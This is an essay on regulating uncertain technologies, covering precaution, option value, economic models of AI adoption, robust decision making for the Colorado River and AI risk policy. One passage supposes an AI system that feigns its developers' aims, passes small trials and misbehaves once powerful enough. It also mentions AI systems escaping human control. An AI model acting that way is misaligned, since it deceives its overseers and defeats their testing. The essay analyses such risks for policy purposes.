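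Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner tested a common criticism of precaution, that it leads governments to regulate harmless things. *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, their 2013 chapter in a European Environment Agency report, reviews 88 cases that somebody had called false alarms. They found only four in which a government had acted against a risk that later proved not to need it: an expected swine flu epidemic in the United States in 1976, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation, and a blight of American maize. In most of the others, the risk was real, scientists had not settled the question, no government had regulated, or the dispute was about trading one risk for another. Hansen and Tickner concluded that the fear of false alarms is misplaced.

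The study is good evidence that critics have used the phrase "false alarm" carelessly. But its sample contains only cases that had become notorious, so four out of 88 doesn't measure how often precautions turn out to be unnecessary. If a government stops a harmless product early, people may never gather the evidence that would clear it, so the case either stays unsettled or never enters the debate. Tickner had also taken part in the Wingspread conference, so he was not a neutral judge, but readers can check his classification case by case.

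In all 88 cases, people were arguing about a danger that somebody had already named, so the study can't show whether the consequences that nobody has named are mostly bad. But the swine flu case shows that precautions can also have unforeseen consequences. The American government vaccinated more than 40 million people against an epidemic that never came, and several hundred of them developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis that can be fatal.

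## Is it better to wait, to go slowly or to learn by using the technology?

Precautionary rules mostly treat a decision about a technology as a choice between going ahead and holding back. A government can also delay the decision, or start on a small scale and see what happens. Whether either is better depends on what people learn in the meantime.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a technology is worth 100 if it is safe and −200 if it is harmful, and the probability of harm is 0.3. Deployment is irreversible, and delaying it by a year reduces its value by 10 per cent.

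| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 | 10 |
| Wait a year, which reveals the truth | 0.9 × 0.7 × 100 | 63 |
| Wait a year, which reveals nothing | 0.9 × 10 | 9 |
| Run a revealing trial at one-tenth scale | 1 + 0.9 × 0.7 × 90 | 57.7 |

Waiting for the truth is worth so much because the government then deploys the technology only if it is safe. The trial gives the government the same information but is worth slightly less, because there is a 30 per cent chance that the trial itself does permanent harm of 20. If the government learns nothing during the year, it faces the same gamble, now worth a tenth less.

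Waiting a year can be worthwhile even if the year is unlikely to reveal the truth. If it has a probability r of revealing the truth and otherwise reveals nothing, waiting is worth 9 + 54r, which is more than the 10 from deploying now when r exceeds about 2 per cent. The threshold is this low because deploying now is barely worthwhile. If the probability of harm were 10 per cent, deploying now would be worth 70, and r would have to exceed 39 per cent. Below a probability of harm of about 5 per cent, the government should deploy at once even if waiting would certainly reveal the truth.

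The result also depends on nobody being able to undo the deployment. Suppose instead that people would discover any harm by using the technology and could withdraw it after losing only 20. Deploying now would then be worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 20, or 64, which is slightly better than waiting.

### What is it worth to keep a choice open?

Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) and the French economist Claude Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974) made this reasoning standard in economics. Henry studied a plan for a ring road around Paris that would have destroyed public forests. He proved that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will make irreversible decisions too often, even if they don't mind risk.

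Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the simplest version. A government can develop a piece of land now or decide next year, when it will know more. Let A be the value of developing next year and B the value of preserving the land. The option value is

E[max(A, B)] − max(E[A], E[B]),

where E means the expected value. The left-hand term is what the government gets if it learns the facts and then chooses, and the right-hand term is what it gets if it has to choose on averages. By Jensen's inequality the difference is never negative. In the technology example it is 63 − 9, or 54. Fisher points out that the option to postpone has value only because the decision maker learns by waiting.

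The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter of a guide to cost-benefit analysis, reports that there is little evidence on how much option value has mattered in practice. It cites a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty about the forests' value justified preserving more of them. But allowing for this uncertainty made much less difference than settling ordinary questions of value, such as what the forests are worth to people in other countries.

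The 1974 result covers cases where choices are all-or-nothing or benefits rise in a straight line. When a government can choose how much to do, the prospect of learning sometimes makes it less cautious. For example, a country that will soon find out how harmful a gas is might emit more of it today, because it can cut back sharply later if the news is bad. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, argue that economists have exaggerated such exceptions and that the real ones probably matter little in practice. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* identifies one of them, which arises when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods.

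A more serious difficulty is that waiting can have irreversible effects too. In the OECD chapter's example of global warming, a government that delays emission cuts avoids spending money it could never recover, but the carbon dioxide emitted in the meantime stays in the air. Patients who die during a delay can't benefit from a drug that regulators approve later. In the technology example, the 10 per cent loss from delay stands for all such harms. Deploying now would be better than waiting for the truth only if that loss were above about 86 per cent, which it could be for a cure for a rapidly fatal disease.

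### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought that people usually learn about a technology's harms too late to do much about them. He called this the "dilemma of control" in a 1980 passage quoted in the Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018). While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee the need. By the time they see the need, change has become "expensive, difficult and time-consuming". *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds the political reason that people who come to depend on a technology have an interest in keeping it.

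Neither half of the dilemma always holds. Henderson warned about leaded petrol while change was still easy, but nobody acted. By the time regulators did, companies had been designing refineries and engines around lead for decades. People learned of the harm from CFCs late but acted fairly quickly. Governments agreed to limit production in 1987, two years after the discovery of the ozone hole, and rich countries had almost stopped making CFCs by 1996. Chemical companies could produce substitutes, and CFCs were a small part of their business. Late control is therefore possible if people have an alternative.

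In *The social control of technology*, Collingridge (1980) recommended decisions that people can reverse or correct, and didn't think better forecasting would solve the problem. He used case studies to show what makes mature technologies inflexible, including entrenched positions, competition, long lead times and large scale. Suppose an electricity company needs 1,000 megawatts. It can build one large plant over ten years, or ten small ones that take two years each. If it builds the small plants in turn, it can discover a design fault in the first and change the other nine. That may be worth paying somewhat more for each unit of electricity.

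This advice appeals to people who can't foresee what will go wrong, because they need to know only how easily they could change course. But they have to forecast that too. The first social media users could close their accounts whenever they liked, but they couldn't infer much from that about how hard it would be for a whole society to give up social media. Competition is another obstacle, since a company that chooses a flexible but more expensive design may lose its customers to one that doesn't.

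### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The American political scientist Aaron Wildavsky put even less trust in forecasts. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that people have become safer mainly by trying things, noticing what goes wrong and correcting it. He contrasted "anticipation", preventing particular dangers before they occur, with "resilience", the capacity to cope with whatever happens. In his view, regulators who require proof that a trial is safe before allowing it prevent the trials that would have shown people how to make things safer.

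Resilience can be a better investment than prevention, as an invented example shows. A town can name 20 possible hazards, each with a 5 per cent chance of occurring. Preventing them would cost £1 million each, or £20 million in total. A good hospital and emergency service would cost £8 million and limit the damage from each hazard to £3 million. On average one hazard would occur, so the total expected cost would be £11 million. The hospital would also help with a 21st hazard that nobody had thought of, whereas the 20 preventive measures might be useless against it.

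Wildavsky accepted that anticipation is better against dangers that we can predict well. He favoured trial and error because it exposes people to many small dangers and teaches them how to avoid large ones. Like Hayek's case for experiment, this argument is weak because it requires people to survive their errors. If one of the 20 hazards would destroy the town, including its hospital, the average harm from the others doesn't matter.

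The same applies to trials of a technology. Suppose that in the original example the harm is 10,000 instead of 200. Even the trial at one-tenth scale now has an expected value of −236, because a 30 per cent chance of losing 1,000 outweighs everything we could learn from it. A trial at one-thousandth scale would be worth 60, if it were still large enough to reveal the truth. But some trials can't be kept small. The Castle Bravo explosion was itself a trial, and an engineered virus that spreads between people could do as much damage after escaping from one laboratory as from a hundred.

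Trial and error also requires people to notice their errors. Drivers could tell at once that leaded petrol made their engines run better, but the lead in their children's blood caused no symptoms that a parent would connect with a car. Drivers ran millions of these trials every day for half a century and learned almost nothing from them about the harm, so scientists had to measure it.

### If society learns by waiting

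Economists have recently built models of how fast to adopt a technology that might do serious harm, and they disagree mainly because they make different assumptions about learning. Acemoglu and Lensman (2023), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that people learn just by letting time pass. In their model, each sector of the economy can use an old technology or a new one that improves faster. If the new one turns out to be disastrous, some of the sectors using it won't be able to switch back.

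If there is going to be a disaster, it is equally likely to begin in any given year, however many sectors have adopted the technology. People therefore become more confident the longer nothing happens. Let μ be the probability that a disaster is coming and λ the yearly rate at which it would arrive. Then μ falls at the rate

λμ(1 − μ).

In the numerical example, μ starts at 20 per cent and λ is 0.05, so a disaster would take 20 years on average to arrive. After 20 years without a disaster, μ falls to about 8 per cent, and after 40 years to about 3 per cent.

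A sector should adopt the new technology once the yearly gain exceeds the expected loss from being stuck with it after a disaster. The least dangerous sectors should go first, and adoption should start slowly and then speed up. In one example, a sector has a 50 per cent chance of being stuck, the damage would be between one and five times its output, and the old technology grows by 2 per cent a year. Full adoption should then take about 40 years if the new technology grows by 2.6 per cent a year, and almost 60 if it grows by 3.8 per cent.

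In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, a better technology should spread more slowly. One reason is that they assume the damage grows with the technology's capability, so a faster-growing technology would also do more harm. Another reason is their discount rate of 4 per cent a year. At that rate, a permanent loss is worth about 71 times the first year's loss if it grows at 2.6 per cent a year, and 500 times if it grows at 3.8 per cent. Most of the benefits are also in the distant future, so a few years' delay gives up only a small part of them.

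The 60-year figure depends heavily on that discount rate, though. At 6 per cent, the same formula gives full adoption after about 24 years. In this example, the new technology also starts out no better than the old one, so waiting loses little at first. The numbers are therefore a poor guide to AI policy, and Acemoglu and Lensman themselves say there is huge uncertainty about them.

In this model, companies would adopt the technology too early because they bear only part of the damage. They may also adopt it in the wrong sectors first. For instance, disinformation might be profitable for a social media company but disastrous for democracy. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxing each sector according to the harm it could do to others, or keeping the technology out of the most dangerous sectors until it seems safe enough.

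### If society learns by using the technology

We often can't learn about a technology's harms by waiting unless someone else is using it. American regulators learned of thalidomide's harms while they waited only because people elsewhere were taking it. *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (Gans, 2024) assumes that nobody learns anything unless somebody uses the technology. In its two-period model, if the technology is harmful, the chance of finding out in the first period equals the level of use as a share of full scale. Use at half scale therefore gives a 50 per cent chance of detecting the harm.

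Suppose in this model, as in the earlier example, that each year of full use is worth 100 if the technology is safe and −200 if it is harmful, and that next year counts for 0.9 as much as this year. Without learning, using the technology is worthwhile only if the probability of harm is below 1/3. If people can learn by using it and can stop after a year, full use is worthwhile up to a probability of about 49 per cent. At 40 per cent, the first year has an expected value of −20, but people learn from it whether to continue, so the second year has an expected value of 0.9 × 0.6 × 100, or 54.

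If people can't stop using a technology, they should usually start on a smaller scale. With a 30 per cent probability of harm, the best level of use in the first year is 59 per cent, whereas somebody who couldn't learn would go straight to full use. If the probability is 36 per cent, the best level is 44 per cent, but somebody who couldn't learn would refuse the technology altogether. Gans compares learning by use with "lab learning", in which people can discover the harm without using the technology more widely. The table shows how each kind of learning changes the best level of use in the first period.

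| | Use can be undone | Use cannot be undone |
|---|---|---|
| People learn by using the technology | Faster | Slower for optimists, faster for some pessimists |
| People learn in the laboratory | No change | Slower for optimists, no change for pessimists |

An optimist here is someone who would use the technology even without learning more. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI companies to pause the training of their most powerful systems for at least six months. It was a proposal for lab learning, because its signatories wanted the companies to spend the time developing shared safety rules. If nobody had done that work, the pause would have been like the year that reveals nothing.

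Gans thinks laboratories are good at finding the harms of drugs and building materials, which behave in much the same way outside the laboratory, but less good at finding harms that depend on how people respond. A test might show that an AI system writes good essays, but not what happens to students' motivation once they all have it. A new social media algorithm might seem harmless for a month but change people's behaviour over several years.

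In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) study beta testing, a middle course in which a company releases a system to a limited group before everyone else. Other economists have classed this as learning by doing, but Gans says that beta testing has little to do with the rate of adoption, because the group can be as small as one likes. Guerreiro and colleagues find that compulsory testing isn't enough by itself, because companies still ignore some of the harm they do to others. If tests are cheap, combining them with legal liability for that harm comes close to the best result.

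### When the company knows more than the regulator

In all of these models the regulator knows how people will learn. A real regulator may not even know what a company has found out. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024), in *Robust Technology Regulation*, look for a policy that works tolerably well whatever the company learns and however quickly. They assume that development can't be reversed and that the company wants more of it than the regulator does.

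They are most concerned about "weak optimism", in which the news is good enough for the company to continue but not good enough for society to benefit if it does. Suppose both gain 100 from success, but harm would lose society 200 and the company only 50. Continuing is better for society only if the probability of harm is below 1/3, but the company will continue if it is below 2/3. If the company's estimate falls from 65 per cent to 60 and then to 50, the company becomes more confident at every step, although society would be better off if it stopped.

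Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that a fixed tax combined with a hard quota gives the best guarantee. The company pays the same tax however much it develops, so the tax doesn't distort its decision about when to stop. If bad news makes the company want to stop early, the regulator would want it to stop too. The quota prevents the company from continuing indefinitely when it is only weakly optimistic.

Suppose that, before anyone learns anything, development up to level l is worth 12l − l² to the company and 4l − l² to the public. The company would choose level 6, at which the public loses 12, and the public would choose level 2. The best guarantee comes from maximising the sum, 16l − 2l², which gives a quota of 4. The tax is then 32, the whole of the company's expected gain. The quota is higher than the public's choice of 2 because the tax compensates the public. This is reasonable for a new financial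 product, but tax revenue does not compensate for a catastrophe. If the revenue is worth little to the public, the quota falls towards 2.

A fixed quota would also stop a technology that turned out to be safe, so the 2024 paper lets the regulator adjust the quota as it learns. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) extends this to a world where people learn both by waiting and by using the technology. It recommends an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far a company may scale up the technology by each date. For example, the regulator might allow a tenth of full scale this year and three tenths next year, but keep the cap at a tenth if bad news arrives. Below the cap, the company pays nothing and may scale up as slowly as it likes.

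The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose if it controlled the technology itself and knew only what it knows now. The proof that this gives the best guarantee is long, but the idea is fairly simple:

1. The company might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. In that case no policy can do better than the regulator's own choice, so no policy can guarantee more than that.
2. Under the cap, a company that knows nothing extra and wants to go faster will go exactly at the limit, which is the regulator's own choice.
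3. A company that goes more slowly must have found a reason to. It cares less about harm than society does, so if caution is worthwhile for the company, it is worthwhile for society too.

The result holds whatever the company's preferences, as long as it is more willing than the regulator to take risks. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies with this guarantee, only the speed limit gives the regulator no reason to abandon it halfway through. This is useful because a company may ignore a rule that it expects the regulator to drop. The approach still works if people can also develop remedies over time, such as vaccines or better safety methods.

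### What the models leave out

None of these models includes a rival who carries on while others wait. Suppose that in the original example a year's wait would reveal the truth, but a more careless rival deploys the technology first with probability r. If the rival's version has an even chance of being harmful, it is worth −50. Waiting is then worth 63(1 − r) − 50r, which is better than deploying now only if r is below 47 per cent. If the rival is exactly as careful as we are, waiting is better for society at any value of r below 1, because there is some chance of learning in time. A company that waits might still lose its market, so it could decide to race even though society would be better off if it waited. An enforceable agreement that both wait would restore the full 63.

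Going slowly is also less useful if the harm appears only at full scale. The damage from CFCs depended on the total amount in the atmosphere, so a trial in a few thousand kitchens would have shown that they worked well as refrigerants but not that they harmed the ozone layer. Similarly, an AI system that pretended to share its developers' aims might behave well in every small trial and misbehave only once it had enough power to succeed.

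A trial that can't detect such a harm may be worse than no trial. Suppose the probability of harm is 50 per cent, so that deploying the technology is worth −50 and a sensible government refuses it. It then runs a trial at one-tenth scale, which detects no harm whether or not the technology is harmful. If the government mistakes this for proof of safety and deploys the rest a year later, the expected result is −5 − 40.5, a loss of about 46. The 2026 model can include side effects that take time or wide use to appear, but limiting the speed of deployment can't reveal what only full deployment would show.

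The models also assume that people know what they are looking for. In the simplest versions, a technology is either good or bad, and if it is bad, someone eventually gets a signal. A year without signs of harm is reassuring only if someone would have noticed the harm. The decades without bad news about CFCs were very little evidence that they were safe, because nobody was looking at the ozone layer.

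Finally, the regulator still needs a probability of harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove their guarantee for every way the company might learn, but they assume that the regulator and the company start with the same estimate of this probability. The cap can be very sensitive to that estimate. In the version of Gans's model where use can't be undone, the best level in the first year is full use if the probability of harm is 20 per cent, 59 per cent of full use if it is 30 per cent, and none if it is 40 per cent. A regulator who could say only that the probability was between 20 and 40 per cent could not use the model to choose among these caps.

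## How can a policy be chosen without a forecast?

A regulator who can't say whether the probability of harm is 20 or 40 per cent may still be able to find out what would make each policy fail. Planners have developed several methods that start from this question and have used them mostly for water supply and flood defence. Some researchers now want to apply similar ideas to AI.

### Robust decision making

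The best-known method is robust decision making, which Lempert, Popper and Bankes developed at RAND in *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (2003). They look for a policy that does reasonably well in many possible futures, because a policy designed for the most likely future may do badly in the others. Lempert argues in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)* (2019) that relying on predictions in a fast-changing world can be counterproductive and sometimes dangerous.

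The method has five steps:

1. List the policies, the uncertainties nobody controls, the models that connect them to outcomes, and the measures of success.
2. Run each policy through many futures on a computer, and record how far it falls short of the best policy in each.
3. Search for the conditions under which a promising policy fails.
4. Revise the policy to cope with those conditions, and test it again.
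5. Show decision makers the trade-offs that remain.

Lempert and colleagues demonstrated this on the problem of how the world economy can grow for a century without ruining the environment. Their model divided the world into a rich North and a poor South. The uncertainties included growth rates, the cost of cutting pollution and how much pollution nature can absorb. They used four measures of success because people differ in whether they care mainly about their own region or the whole world, and in how much they think the environment matters.

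One policy, No Increase, made pollution per unit of output fall as fast as the economy grew. It looked good until a computer search found futures in which cutting pollution in the South cost about ten times as much as in the past. Holding to the target in those futures wrecked the Southern economy. A revised policy, Safety Valve, added an escape clause that relaxed the target if the yearly cost went above 1 per cent of national income.

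Safety Valve failed badly in only 51 of 2,278 futures. In the worst one they found, pollution caused waves of epidemics while the escape clause prevented any serious effort to reduce it. A stricter policy did better in the 51 futures but worse in the rest. To compare the two, Lempert and colleagues calculated each policy's expected regret as

(2,227 × S + φ × 51 × F) / (2,227 + φ × 51),

where S is its average regret in the futures where Safety Valve works, F is its average regret in the futures where Safety Valve fails, and φ is how many times likelier each of the failing futures is than each of the others. Safety Valve is the better choice unless φ is nearly 10. If φ is 10, the 51 futures have a combined probability of 510/2,737, or about 19 per cent.

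The last step therefore still requires a probability, but decision makers no longer need a separate one for every growth rate and cost. They need only judge whether the chance of one kind of future is above or below about 19 per cent. Many people who couldn't give a precise figure could make that judgement, though somebody who has no idea whether the chance is 1 per cent or 50 could not.

The computer spread its futures evenly over ranges that people had chosen, and wider ranges would have given a different count, so "51 of 2,278" does not mean a 2 per cent chance of failure. Lempert and colleagues also say that their model was too simple to support real policy advice.

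### The Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States, and nobody knows how much it will carry in thirty years. In a 2012 study, the US Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's big dams, tested the existing system in 23,508 possible futures. Each combined a sequence of river flows with one of six forecasts of demand and one of two assumptions about how the reservoirs would operate.

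One aim was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, a reservoir near Las Vegas, at least 1,000 feet above sea level. The system was likely to fail if the river's flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the long run and less than 13 million during an eight-year drought. (An acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres.) Both conditions appear in the historical record.

The analysts then tested ways of saving water or finding more. Groves, Fischbach and Bloom (2012) report in *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges* that conservation in cities and on farms and the desalination of groundwater consistently helped. In futures where the flow declined, the packages that best protected Lake Mead cost $5.5 to $7.5 billion a year, while one chosen for its environmental benefits cost about $5 billion but left the lake too low more often. In later work, Evan Bloom found that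 if a severe decline had a probability of about 30 per cent or more, all these measures together would probably be too little, and the region would need something more drastic, such as new water markets.

The Bureau of Reclamation has used the approach again to prepare for the end of 2026, when the river's current operating rules expire. Its *DMDU Overview and Approach* (2026), where DMDU stands for decision making under deep uncertainty, explains why the bureau didn't rely on probabilities. The estimated risk of a low reservoir can change a great deal depending on the flows assumed, and scientists don't agree on which flows to assume. So the bureau tested each proposed set of rules against 1,200 futures, which combined 400 sequences of flows with three starting reservoir levels.

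It found, for example, that one proposal would probably let Lake Powell, the other great reservoir, fall below 3,500 feet if any ten-year drought averaged less than 11.9 million acre-feet a year. The driest ten years on record, 2012 to 2021, averaged 11.8 million. Planners can use this result without predicting the climate, because a repeat of those ten years would be enough to cause the failure. The Bureau of Reclamation published its final assessment of the proposals, the *Post-2026 Colorado River Reservoir Operations Final EIS* (2026), in July.

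### Plans that change

Often no fixed policy does well in every future, so planners can use an adaptive pathway, a plan that sets out now what to do later under different conditions. It names signposts (the things to monitor) and triggers (the readings at which to act). In the 2012 Colorado study, a simulated manager checked the levels of the two lakes and the previous five years' flow every year, and started the next project on a list when they fell too low. This avoided paying for every project in wet futures. In Bloom's tests, triggers that prompted earlier action kept the lake high enough in more futures but could cost more.

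London's flood defences follow a plan of this kind, adopted in 2012. The Environment Agency monitors the sea level and other indicators and reviews the plan regularly. In 2023 it brought forward the deadline for raising the river walls upstream of the Thames Barrier by 15 years, to 2050.

An adaptive plan still depends on a forecast of how fast things can change. Suppose, with invented figures, that a city will need a new barrier once the sea has risen 60 centimetres, and that building one takes 20 years. If the sea rises 1 centimetre a year, the city should start building when the rise reaches 40 centimetres. But if the rate then increases to 2 centimetres a year, the barrier will be ten years late.

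Signposts can also be slow to show what is happening. In one of Bloom's simulations, the river was in severe decline, and a planner initially gave this a probability of 25 per cent. By 2040 she had ruled out a stable river but still couldn't be sure the decline was severe.

### Info-gap theory

The Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim proposed a different test in *Information-Gap Decision Theory* (2001). We start with our best estimate of an uncertain quantity and decide what result we would accept. An option's robustness is how far off the estimate can be, in either direction, before the option gives an unacceptable result. We choose the most robust option.

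In the earlier example, deploying a technology is worth 100 − 200p and going slowly is worth 60 − 80p, where p is the probability of disaster. Suppose we estimate p at 0.1. If we would accept any expected value of at least 20, deploying is acceptable up to a p of 0.4 and going slowly up to 0.5, so going slowly tolerates a larger error in our estimate. If we insist on at least 40, the limits are 0.3 and 0.25, so deploying tolerates the larger error. A person who is satisfied with less should therefore choose the more cautious policy in this case. We can reach this conclusion without knowing how likely any error is.

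The mathematician Moshe Sniedovich objects that the method searches only around the estimate. Ben-Haim recommends it for severe uncertainty, when the estimate may be very poor, and then there is little reason to focus on values near it. Suppose a river's flow could be anything from 8 to 20, and our estimate is 15. Plan A works for flows from 13 to 17. Plan B works for all flows except those between 13.5 and 14, when the reservoir is already low but the emergency cuts haven't begun. Info-gap theory favours plan A because it tolerates an error of 2, while plan B tolerates an error of only 1. Yet plan B works across 96 per cent of the range and plan A across only a third. With an estimate of 10, plan A would fail even if the estimate were exactly right, and the theory would favour plan B.

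Sniedovich also argues that the theory is really maximin, since it checks the worst result within each distance of the estimate. Ben-Haim answers that maximin requires us to know the worst case, whereas his method only measures how wrong the estimate could be before the result becomes unacceptable. This addresses the maximin objection better than the objection that the estimate is poor. Values near the estimate deserve more attention only if they are more likely, and the theory was meant to avoid judgments of likelihood. Robust decision making is less open to this objection because it searches the whole range of possibilities that people have listed.

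### Applying the methods to AI

For AI, there are more proposals than results. A 2026 review for RAND by Sarma and colleagues, drafted mostly by language models under human direction, recommends treating forecasts of general AI as scenarios to prepare for, as defence planners treat a war over Taiwan. They prepare for the war without first agreeing on its probability, because it is plausible and would be very serious. The review recommends starting with measures that are useful whether general AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, such as technical experts in government and independent tests of what AI systems can do.

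Other measures should wait for evidence. Under the review's scheme, security rules should respond when a system demonstrates a dangerous ability, and help for displaced workers can respond to actual changes in jobs and wages, provided that governments have built the means to deliver it. The review also suggests that planners should reconsider any assumption of slow progress if AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks by themselves, or if they automate more than half of AI research.

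Sarma and colleagues advise against making such signposts into automatic triggers. They note that AI has already passed thresholds that would once have seemed remarkable, and policy didn't change dramatically in response to any of them, partly because people disagreed about what they meant. But this could also be a reason to commit in advance, since a threshold offers little protection if people can reinterpret it when they reach it. Sarma and colleagues also concede that if the shortest forecasts are right, many of the preparations they recommend would not be ready in time.

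Their list of measures that make sense on any timeline includes steady support for American AI research. That may be right if the only uncertainty is when powerful AI will arrive. But a policy is robust only against the uncertainties considered in choosing it. If we are also unsure whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more likely, the same support could be harmful in some futures.

Carpenter and colleagues concentrate on imagining more possible futures. In their method, "dark speculation", one group writes detailed stories of possible AI catastrophes, and insurance underwriters independently estimate the probability and cost of each. The groups repeat this to identify events that no one had imagined. American insurers already do something similar for terrorism. In 2024 a government programme asked them to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular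 street corner in Atlanta.

Suppose, for example, that the kinds of AI accident seen so far cost an average of £5 million a year. The writers describe 40 new kinds, and the underwriters estimate that each has a one in 1,000 chance of happening in any year and would cost £500 million. These add £20 million a year to the expected loss, bringing it to £25 million, so anyone who counted only past accidents would set aside just a fifth of the expected loss.

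Carpenter and colleagues expect the process to calm some fears too, because an underwriter may conclude that a frightening story is very improbable. But Tversky and Koehler showed that people tend to think an event more likely when it is described in detail, and these stories are deliberately detailed. Underwriters also know a lot about bombs and buildings, but they have no claims data on AI systems that escape human control. Carpenter and colleagues accept that their method can't remove the deepest uncertainty, and events nobody has imagined still add nothing to the £25 million.

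### Resilience

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue against basing policy on such probabilities. They say we have no suitable reference class for human extinction by AI, no theory from which to calculate its probability, and no evidence that forecasters can estimate it well. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 3 per cent among experts and 0.38 per cent among superforecasters.

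In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor, like Wildavsky, propose a policy of resilience. They favour measures such as requiring companies to report accidents, protecting whistleblowers and helping defenders use AI to find flaws in software. They oppose non-proliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands. Non-proliferation might help if the main danger is a superintelligent system that nobody can control, but if AI is a normal technology, the policy would concentrate power and create single points of failure. They argue that resilience is useful in more of the possible futures.

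Scott Alexander and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project replied in *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) that people are already adopting AI much faster than this view implies. They also objected to giving a danger low priority by calling it speculative. The proposal they criticized has the same limit as Wildavsky's, because a society can't recover from extinction.

Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that non-proliferation might fail too, and that a liberal government shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of beliefs that reasonable people reject. That is a serious argument about who should bear the burden of proof, a question that unreliable probabilities can't settle. But their case for resilience depends much more on their forecast that AI will spread through the economy over decades, leaving time to notice and correct problems. If they are right, resilience is probably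 the best policy. But if AI could become uncontrollable within a few years, a government would need other measures too, and some of those might conflict with resilience.

### Futures nobody has listed

The main objection to all these methods is that somebody still chooses which futures to consider. That choice can change the result even when nobody has forgotten anything important. Suppose an analyst tests two plans in 1,000 futures, and plan A succeeds in 900 of them and plan B in 800. She then adds 500 drier futures, in which plan A succeeds 100 times and plan B 300. Plan A's score is now 67 per cent and plan B's is 73 per cent, so the ranking reverses. The bureau ranks its proposals for the Colorado by scores of this kind.

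Some experts made this sort of complaint about the bureau's 2026 draft. Aspen Journalism's *Colorado River experts say some management options don't go far enough* reports their view that the draft's estimates of the river's flow didn't allow for future scarcity caused by climate change. The bureau says that its futures include conditions outside the historical record, and points out that a failure threshold doesn't depend on any set of flows being correct. Someone who expects a much drier river can still compare their own forecast with the figure of 11.9 million acre-feet. This is a good defence of the thresholds, but not of the rankings.

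Unimagined events are harder to deal with. Lempert and colleagues asked RAND experts to think of surprises that might defeat Safety Valve. They suggested a technological breakthrough, a global epidemic, and a generation that lived in virtual worlds and cared about nothing we value. The breakthrough did the most damage, but the alternative became better only if each future in which Safety Valve failed was about five times as likely as each of the others. Lempert and colleagues admit that with more time or a better process the experts would have found surprises that did defeat the policy.

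We can often prepare for an effect without imagining its cause. A model that includes very low river flows covers a drought, a change in snowfall and any other cause that reduces the flow, including ones nobody has thought of. This approach fails when a surprise affects something the model leaves out. Any model of CFCs in 1928, for example, would have left out the ozone layer, which CFCs were later found to damage.

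We can also roughly estimate how many harms we have missed. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch and counting the marked fish in the next. Suppose two teams separately list the harms a technology could cause. The first lists 40, the second lists 30, and 12 appear on both lists. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40, or 30 per cent. If it has also found 30 per cent of all the harms, there are about 100 in total. The teams have listed 58 between them, so about 42 are missing. This estimate is probably too low, because people with similar training tend to think of the same things. Two teams of refrigeration engineers in 1928 might have produced identical lists, which would have given an estimate of zero missing harms.
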